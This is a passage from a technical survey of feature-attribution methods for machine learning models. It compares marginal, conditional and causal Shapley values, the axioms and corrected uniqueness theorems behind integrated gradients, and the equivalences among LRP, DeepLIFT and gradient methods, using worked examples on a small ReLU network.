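All of these answers are Shapley values, but each is for a different game. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as an argument for any particular method. People find the axioms attractive as statements about the model $f$, but the theorem guarantees them only for the value function $v$.

They also found a defect in conditional values computed directly from training data. If each of an input's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies that input. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Such unique values are common in continuous measurements. On records of 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten features. The conditional method gave credit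 to the seven unused features, and when they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten got identical attributions. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

Their claim that conditional values also break linearity is less convincing. Their example adds two models with one feature each to get a model with two features, so the games being compared have different players. If both features are players in all three games, the conditional attributions for the two models add up to those for their sum.

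They solve this by stating the axioms for $f$. Using an older theorem about cost sharing, they prove that, under some technical conditions, Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry, a null-feature axiom, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. The theorem connects the axioms to the model but takes the baseline as given, and on the small network the choice of baseline alone determines whether the attributions are $(3/2,\, 1/2)$ or $(0,\, 1)$.

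### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation, which equals it when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition in the first place, and they wrote partly to dissuade others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

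They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that someone enters into the program. Age and income are related among applicants, but a programmer can enter a different age and leave the income field alone. Only the entered numbers cause the output. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to given values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. If the entries in $S$ are set by hand and the others keep their usual joint distribution, then

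$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. The derivation requires no knowledge of how age and income affect each other, and a feature that the program ignores always gets zero.

Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They trained linear models, took $\alpha_j (x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution of a feature with weight $\alpha_j$, and found that marginal values came much closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model this expression is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison favored marginal values by construction.

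### The case for staying on the data

The marginal rule pairs values that may never occur together. In the example, it evaluates the network at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, although the data contain neither. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal values. Training constrains a network's outputs on the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that respect the relations among features in the data, but its outputs for other inputs may be arbitrary.

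The small network shows how much can depend on such outputs. Suppose a model returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$, as our network does, but returns $a$ at $(1,0)$ and $b$ at $(0,1)$. Its marginal Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are

$$\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-b}{4},\;\; \tfrac12 - \tfrac{a-b}{4}\right).$$

The marginal values differ from an equal split only because of the network's outputs at two inputs that never occur. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make the same predictions as our network on all the data, yet their marginal values are $(1,\, 0)$ and $(0,\, 1)$. The conditional values are $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ for all three.

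Frye and colleagues show that this difference can hide discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal importance of sex fell to zero. Conditional values explained both networks similarly. In a second experiment, they generated data with 20 correlated features and made outliers by altering the first five. A model identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest values. Marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data and two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often, although the experimenters had the advantage of knowing the exact distribution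 of the data.

One can reply that $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are different programs. A person who can change only one of the two entries on a form will get different results from them, and conditional values hide this difference. In the census example, conditional values can give sex the same credit whether a network reads it directly or infers it from occupation and marital status, and an auditor may need to know which. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

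Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities of the outcome $y$, its conditional value function approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of $y$ given the present features alone. They tested this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional importance in a single fixed model. Either side could cite the proof, because it implies that conditional values indicate which features predict the outcome but reveal less about the particular model as it becomes more accurate.

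### Objections to both, and a choice by purpose

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. It repeats the objection to marginal values with an example in which an engineer adds the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third feature. Replacing any one of the three then usually produces an impossible input, because the third feature no longer equals the product of the other two.

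They object that conditional values depend on which features the analyst includes, since features the network doesn't use can get credit. If we record a third feature that always equals the other two, the small network's conditional values change from $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ to $(1/3,\, 1/3,\, 1/3)$, although the network is the same. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on four features, without body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it got credit and the other features became relatively less important.

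Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general solution to feature importance. Chen and colleagues disagree, and support their distinction between the loan applicant and the cancer biologist with two experiments. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ranking. For a cancer study, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

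Chen and colleagues' distinction between being "true to the model" and "true to the data" is useful, but the loan experiment is weak evidence for it. In a linear model, resetting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, so the experiment was almost certain to favor the marginal ranking. The gene experiment is a fairer test. When they switched to a type of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values spread the credit over those genes too. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the value function.

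Marginal values are usually the default in practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software compute them by default. The literature is less consistent about which value function is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard, and both cite Lundberg and Lee.

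Much recent work on conditional values concerns estimation, since the conditional distributions are usually unknown and there is one for every coalition. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package with many estimators, and the paper on tabular foundation models uses large networks pretrained on tables for the same task. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the attributions. According to the paper on semiparametric inference, *shapr* doesn't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it returns.

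### Causal value functions

Neither rule depends on why two features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula as Janzing and colleagues, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but applies the intervention to the features in the world. Setting one feature then changes the features it causes, but not its own causes.

Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the example. Setting $x_1$ to 1 makes $x_2$ equal to 1 as well, and the output is 2. Setting $x_2$ to 1 has no effect on $x_1$, so the average output stays at 1. Feature $x_2$ therefore adds nothing in either order, and the values are $(1,\, 0)$. Other causal relations can produce exactly the same data:

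| Relation between the features | Small network | $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| A third variable causes both | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |
| Each influences the other | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The third row contains the marginal values and the fourth the conditional ones. The last column offers a compromise on unused features. There, $x_2$ gets credit from $g$ only if it influences $x_1$, which $g$ uses. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect and can report it separately. In the first row, the small network's credit to $x_1$ is a direct effect of $3/4$ plus an indirect effect of $1/4$.

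Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because season affects temperature, so they explained the cool autumn day and the mild winter day differently. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, but they say that user studies still have to confirm it. Someone auditing only the model could reasonably prefer the marginal values.

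The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Rowat and Feige use causal knowledge in another way, by adding causes before their effects. Heskes and colleagues object that assuming a causal link of zero strength can make these values jump. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, assuming such a link changes the attribution from $(1/4,\, 1/4)$ to $(0,\, 1/2)$.

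All causal methods need information that the data may not contain, as the four rows of the table show. Sometimes that information is available, as when one column of a dataset is computed from another. *RelShap* (2026) handles this case by moving part of the credit from the derived column to the original. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which, from the data. No method that relies on the data alone could tell the first two rows of the table apart without further assumptions.

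Other researchers explain the real outcome $Y$ instead of the model's output. The do-Shapley value uses $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) computes it under the assumptions that the causal graph is known and that the data determine the effect of every intervention. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes the second condition easier to check by proving that it holds for all $2^d$ coalitions if it holds for each feature alone. The paper also gives an exact algorithm that reduces computation by evaluating each group of equivalent coalitions only once. For example, if $x_1$ affects the outcome only through $x_2$, setting $x_1$ changes nothing once $x_2$ is set, so the coalitions $\{2\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$ have the same value. The number of groups ranges from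 about $d$ to $2^d$, depending on the graph.

The do-Shapley value fails when the features are effects of the outcome. Changing a patient's blood glucose reading doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes, so the reading gets no credit, although a doctor would look at it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes such a patient, who ate breakfast before the test. Under conditional values, a larger breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it could also explain a high reading. Breakfast is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is unrelated to the disease but useful for interpreting the test. Martin and Haufe find that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues have the same fault in this case.

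Their remedy is to observe the feature whose credit they are computing and intervene only on the others:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid X_j,\, do(X_S)] - \mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid do(X_S)].$$

Breakfast then gets zero and glucose keeps its credit. But this expression is no longer the difference between a single value function's values at two coalitions, because $X_j$ is observed when it joins and set by intervention afterwards. The contributions along an order need not add up to the total, so the method is not guaranteed to satisfy completeness, and Shapley's uniqueness theorem no longer applies.

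## Can attributions built from gradients also be derived from axioms?

With a fixed baseline, a Shapley value depends only on the network's outputs at the $2^d$ coalitions. Gradient methods also depend on the network's behavior between the baseline and the input. Some of them also have uniqueness theorems, which researchers adapted from the economics of cost sharing. The first of these theorems was false as stated, and the corrected versions need more assumptions.

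### Path methods

A path method follows a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline, $\gamma(0) = x'$, to the input, $\gamma(1) = x$. Over a very short stretch of the curve, feature $i$ changes by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, which changes the output by that amount times the partial derivative. Adding up these small contributions gives the attribution:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\;\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

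Integrated gradients uses the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$, on which each feature changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

Every path method satisfies completeness. By the chain rule, the sum of the integrands over all features is the rate at which the output changes along the curve, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

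$$\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\,dt = f(x) - f(x').$$

For a ReLU network, the gradient has to exist at almost every point of the curve. This condition can fail if the curve runs along a border between linear regions, but not if it only crosses borders.

On the small network, the formula again gives $(4/3,\, 2/3)$, because the gradient is zero until the line crosses the only border at $t = 1/3$ and is $(2,1)$ after that.

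Other curves give other attributions. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. On the small network, a monotone path crosses the border $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$ at some point $(a,\, 1-2a)$. From there $x_1$ rises by $1 - a$ and $x_2$ by $2a$, so the attribution is $(2-2a,\; 2a)$. The straight line crosses at $a = 1/3$. Changing $x_1$ fully before $x_2$ gives $a = 1/2$ and the attribution $(1,1)$, while the opposite order gives $a = 0$ and $(2,0)$. The Shapley value, $(3/2,\, 1/2)$, is the average of these last two attributions. In general, the Shapley value is the average of $n!$ path methods, one for each order in which the features can switch from baseline to input.

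Software approximates the integral with a sum. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, includes code that averages the gradient at 50 evenly spaced points. On the small network, 34 of those points are past the border, so the code would return $(1.36,\, 0.68)$. These attributions sum to 2.04 instead of 2, which shows that more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. By comparison, for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in just one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over takes 10,000 evaluations of the network.

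### The axioms of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part, which later papers call "dummy", gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
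- Linearity: the attribution for $a f_1 + b f_2$ is $a$ times the attribution for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the attribution for $f_2$.
- Completeness, which all path methods satisfy.
- Symmetry preservation: the weaker form of Shapley's symmetry axiom, which covers only interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. The function $1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but it is flat beyond $x = 1$, so its gradient at the input is zero. The blog post describes the same effect in an image network that labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, even though gradient times input summed to only 0.000046. As the picture was brightened gradually from black, the score levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness.

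Integrated gradients avoids this by including the darker pictures, but much of the credit it assigns then comes from inputs unlike the photograph. It is therefore open to the same objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raise against Shapley values, which is that they rely on unrealistic inputs.

Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, satisfy sensitivity but violate implementation invariance. They pass the output score back through the layers using ratios of finite differences instead of derivatives. The chain rule does not hold for such ratios, so the attributions can depend on how the layers are arranged, even when the function they compute stays the same.

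### Infinitely many small players

The formula for integrated gradients is much older than the method. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each negligible alone.

To see the connection in the small network, we can cut the change in each feature into three equal pieces and treat the six pieces as players. The Shapley values of the three $x_1$ pieces sum to 1.35, and those of the $x_2$ pieces to 0.65. With thousands of pieces, a random order almost always adds the two features at nearly the same rate, so the inputs along the way lie close to the straight line. Each piece contributes roughly its size times the partial derivative at that point, and the totals approach $(4/3,\, 2/3)$.

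*Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the theory into a pricing rule, now called Aumann–Shapley pricing. The rule suits goods such as telephone minutes, where each unit is a tiny part of the total. Ancona and colleagues doubt that it suits models with few features, each of which may have a large effect. A loan applicant, for example, enters their income as a single amount rather than adding it one dollar at a time.

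In a cost-sharing problem, agents demand quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a rule divides the cost of supplying them. Zero demand costs nothing, higher demand never costs less, and nobody pays a negative amount. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved that, for cost functions with continuous derivatives, a rule that divides the full cost is additive and satisfies dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The average may run over infinitely many paths, and its weights may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

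Moulin and Vohra's *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003) covers the case of indivisible units. If every agent demands exactly one unit, the problem becomes an ordinary cooperative game, and the averages of paths become the random-order values from Weber's theorem. Moulin and Vohra also point out that the dummy axiom can conflict with another reasonable principle, charging equal demands equally. Post offices follow this principle when they charge the same for rural and urban letters, although the costs differ.

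### What was wrong with the uniqueness claims

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing Friedman's theorem instead of giving a proof. They then argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks, because a network's output can fall as a feature rises, its output at the baseline need not be zero, and attributions can be negative. When attributions can be negative, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which cost sharing rules out.

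Attribution along a non-monotone path can satisfy all four axioms and still give a result that no average of monotone paths can produce. One example is the function $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, input $(1,0)$ and the path $(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0)$. On the second leg $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and on the third $x_2$ lowers it back to 0, so the attribution is $(1,\,-1)$. Every monotone path keeps $x_2$ at 0 and gives $(0,0)$, so any average of them also gives $(0,0)$.

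Paths with detours can give much worse attributions on the small network. The loop $(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,1) \to (0,0)$ subtracts 1 from the share of $x_1$ and adds 1 to the share of $x_2$. If a path makes six such loops and then changes $x_1$ before $x_2$, the attribution is $(-5,\, 7)$. Completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance therefore do not exclude this pair.

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. They proved that, for networks with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds to the network a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls along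 these paths, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions.

The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the method is defined and almost none of the averaged paths run along a border. On the small network, no monotone path can run along the border, because both features increase from baseline to input while the border slopes downwards. The four axioms therefore allow exactly the attribution pairs between $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

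Lundstrom and colleagues found the same mistake in two later papers. In one, Sundararajan and Najmi reduced attribution to cost sharing to prove a uniqueness result for integrated gradients. Their theorem on Shapley values with a fixed baseline also relies on cost-sharing results, so its proof needs non-negative shares too, either as an extra axiom or as a consequence of the other axioms. The other paper introduced a path that gradually sharpens a blurred picture. A pixel may brighten and then darken along this path, so the path need not be monotone and can violate non-decreasing positivity.

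Sarpong and Commey list other alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the network. The theorem requires the weights on the paths to be the same for every network. An adaptive method that keeps to monotone paths still satisfies completeness, dummy and non-decreasing positivity, so it must break linearity unless it always agrees with some fixed average of paths.

### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

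The repaired theorem still permits the Shapley value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Some of these sets concern analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Networks built from smooth units such as the sigmoid are analytic, but ReLU networks generally are not.

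| Conditions | Functions | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks | Yes, wherever integrated gradients exists |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks | Yes, wherever integrated gradients exists |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions | Yes, if one adds non-decreasing positivity or restates symmetric monotonicity without derivatives |
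| A fixed rule for monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation | Analytic functions | No, but a separate limit theorem connects them |

The first set corrects the original claim about symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with noticing in 2021 that paths other than the straight line also preserve symmetry. One such path comes from serial cost sharing, a rule that Friedman also studied. With a baseline of zeros and positive inputs, all features rise at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its input value. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,3)$, this path gives $(1/2,\, 5/2)$, while the straight line gives $(3/2,\, 3/2)$. Both paths satisfy symmetry preservation, because it applies only when the two features have equal values, and they then move together on either path.

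Affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing units not change the attributions, rules out the serial path. If we measure $x_2$ in units three times as large, the input becomes $(1,1)$, the serial path becomes straight, and its attribution changes to $(3/2,\, 3/2)$.

The weak point of this first result is the requirement of a single path. The Shapley value preserves symmetry and does not depend on units, so the theorem excludes it only because it averages over several paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the requirement on the grounds that using one path takes the least computation, but that has no bearing on whether the credit is right.

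The second set includes proportionality, which applies to models that depend only on the sum of their features. With a baseline of zeros, it requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. For example, if a return depends only on the total sum invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to their stake. Together with affine scale invariance, this axiom determines the attributions for the small network. Measuring $x_1$ in half-units turns it into $u = 2x_1$, so the output is $\max(0,\, u + x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(2,1)$. Proportionality then splits the output of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives $(4/3,\, 2/3)$, whereas the Shapley value splits it 3 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

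Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in two different models. Suppose that everywhere between baseline and input, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is at most the derivative of $g$ with respect to $x_j$. Then the attribution of $x_i$ in $f$, divided by the change in $x_i$, must be at most the attribution of $x_j$ in $g$, divided by the change in $x_j$. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution. The idea goes back to Young, who used it in 1985 to characterise Aumann–Shapley pricing.

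For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace the derivatives with the effects of very small steps, which exist even at a border. On the small network, a small step in $x_1$ always has the same effect on $f$ as an equal step in $x_2$ has on $2f$. So the share of $x_1$ in $f$ must equal the share of $x_2$ in $2f$, which by linearity is twice the share of $x_2$ in $f$. Completeness then gives $(4/3,\, 2/3)$ again.

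The fourth set of axioms starts from monomials, which are products of powers such as $x_1^{m_1} x_2^{m_2}$, where each $x_i$ is measured from the baseline. It requires each feature's share to be proportional to its exponent. A continuity axiom extends the rule to other functions by requiring the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials to approach those for the function itself.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this result for all analytic functions, but it requires the Taylor series around the baseline to converge all the way to the input. For the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with baseline 0, the series converges only for $|z| < \pi$. At an input of 4, the outputs of the Taylor polynomials do not converge, so their integrated gradients, which sum to the change in those outputs, do not converge either.

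### Kinks in ReLU networks

The limit theorem in the table's last row replaces every ReLU with softplus, the smooth function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which approaches $\max(0, z)$ as $\alpha$ grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the integrated gradients of the smoothed network approach those of the original if almost all of the straight line avoids the borders. For the small network, $\alpha = 1$ gives about $(1.21,\, 0.60)$, and $\alpha = 10$ agrees with $(4/3,\, 2/3)$ to four decimal places. The theorem shows that integrated gradients behaves consistently under smoothing, but not that the monomial axioms determine attributions for ReLU networks.

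The condition on the line matters, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example $\max(x_1, x_2)$ illustrates. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined at $(1,1)$. It is defined at nearby inputs but unstable, giving all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1.01,\, 1)$ and to $x_2$ at $(1,\, 1.01)$. The Shapley value is close to $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ at both inputs.

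Smoothing cannot fill the gap without violating another axiom, implementation invariance. A network can compute the maximum as $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, and replacing the ReLU with softplus gives $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ at $(1,1)$ for every softplus parameter $\alpha$. Applying the ReLU twice in a row leaves the function unchanged, but smoothing then gives $(1/3,\, 2/3)$, so the result depends on how the network computes the function.

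Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that integrated gradients can change arbitrarily fast with the input when a network has ReLU or maximum units. The rate of change is bounded if the network's gradient itself changes at a bounded rate, as in many smooth networks.

### Where integrated gradients and Shapley values part

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for the smooth function $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. The gradient is $(2x_1x_2,\; x_1^2)$, which equals $(2t^2,\, t^2)$ at the point $(t,t)$ on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrating from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives attributions of $(2/3,\, 1/3)$, in proportion to the exponents. In the coalition game, the output is 0 unless both features are present, so the Shapley value is $(1/2,\, 1/2)$.

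Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance, but the Shapley value violates symmetric monotonicity. The two methods differ on $x_1^2 x_2$ when both features go from 0 to 1. The derivative of this function with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which is also the derivative of $x_1^3/3$ with respect to $x_1$. Symmetric monotonicity therefore requires $x_2$ to get the same attribution in $x_1^2 x_2$ as $x_1$ gets in $x_1^3/3$. That attribution is $1/3$ by dummy and completeness, because $x_1^3/3$ depends only on $x_1$. This leaves $2/3$ for $x_1$ in $x_1^2 x_2$. The Shapley value instead gives each feature $1/2$.

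The Shapley value does satisfy the weaker version that compares the same feature in two models. If the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is at least as large everywhere in the second model, then every marginal contribution of $x_i$ is also at least as large there. The disagreement is therefore about whether different features with equal derivatives should receive equal attributions.

For the monomial $x_1^{100} x_2$, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it naive to split the attribution equally, because evaluating the function multiplies by $x_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2$ only once. Their argument depends on values between the baseline and the input being meaningful. If each feature records whether a word occurs in a sentence, it can only be 0 or 1, and $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ are equal for every sentence. With baseline $(0,\, 0)$ and input $(1,\, 1)$, the Shapley value gives $(1/2,\, 1/2)$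 for both functions, while integrated gradients gives $(2/3,\, 1/3)$ for the first and $(1/2,\, 1/2)$ for the second. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to functions that are equal at all inputs, and these two differ at inputs such as $(1/2,\, 1)$, which no sentence can produce.

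## Do the methods used on deep networks reduce to a common formula?

Many attribution methods for deep networks began as procedures rather than formulas. They pass the output score back one layer at a time until it reaches the input features. Researchers later found that some of these procedures are gradient methods written differently, and then looked for formulas that also cover methods that remove features.

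### One backward step

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave the output unit a "relevance" equal to the output. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

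Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. Each unit adds up the shares it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

The small network has one unit with output 2, to which $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 1. If the calculation leaves out the bias, the constant $-1$, their shares are $2 \cdot 2/3 = 4/3$ and $2 \cdot 1/3 = 2/3$, which match integrated gradients. If the bias counts as a third contributor, the denominator becomes $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and the bias gets $-1$. The features then get 2 and 1, which match gradient times input.

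Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a set of constraints, and point out that algorithms satisfying them can give different results. Requiring the attributions to sum to the output does not ensure that they are sensible. For a linear classifier, one could divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, but every feature would then get the same sign as the prediction, even features that counted against it. A common variant, $\epsilon$-LRP, increases the magnitude of the denominator by a small number $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by almost zero.

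*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. Its "rescale" rule gives a nonlinear unit the multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta z$, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the change in the feature.

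In the small network, $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ rises from $-1$ to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is $2/3$ and the attribution is $(4/3,\, 2/3)$. Integrated gradients gives the same result because, for a single unit, the average slope along the straight line is $\Delta y/\Delta z$.

With more layers, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can differ because the average of a product of slopes need not equal the product of their averages. For $\max(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives $(2/3,\, 1/3)$ and DeepLIFT gives $(1/2,\, 1/2)$. The single unit $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ has the same outputs everywhere in the rectangle between baseline and input, but DeepLIFT gives it $(2/3,\, 1/3)$, so DeepLIFT's attributions depend on the network's structure as well as on the function it computes.

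### Equivalences and their conditions

Ancona and colleagues put these methods into one formula. A partial derivative is a sum over all routes from the feature to the output, where each route contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ at its nonlinear units. They proved that $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT do the same calculation with a different factor in place of the slope:

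| Method | Factor at each nonlinear unit | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| $\epsilon$-LRP | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

In the last row, $\bar z$ is the unit's input when the network processes the baseline. The proof for $\epsilon$-LRP assumes that biases absorb relevance and that $\epsilon$ is negligible, so it applies to the version that gives $(2, 1)$ on the small network.

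It follows that $\epsilon$-LRP equals gradient times input if all nonlinear units are ReLUs, because $\sigma(z)/z$ and the slope are both 1 for an active unit and both 0 for an inactive one. Under the ratio rule, this equivalence can fail for other piecewise linear units. For example, $\min(1, z)$ has ratio $1/2$ but slope 0 at $z = 2$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states the equivalence for all piecewise linear units, which is too broad. It also follows that $\epsilon$-LRP equals DeepLIFT if the network has no biases, $\sigma(0) = 0$ and the baseline is zero, because every $\bar z$ is then zero.

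A ReLU network without biases meets both sets of conditions. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same attributions on such a network, because multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. All the differences among these four methods on ReLU networks therefore come from biases. If the bias of $-1$ is removed from the small network, it outputs 3 and all four methods give $(2, 1)$.

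Equivalent methods have the same faults. For $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, $\epsilon$-LRP gives $x$ an attribution of zero, as the gradient does, although Sundararajan and colleagues had said that LRP satisfies their sensitivity axiom.

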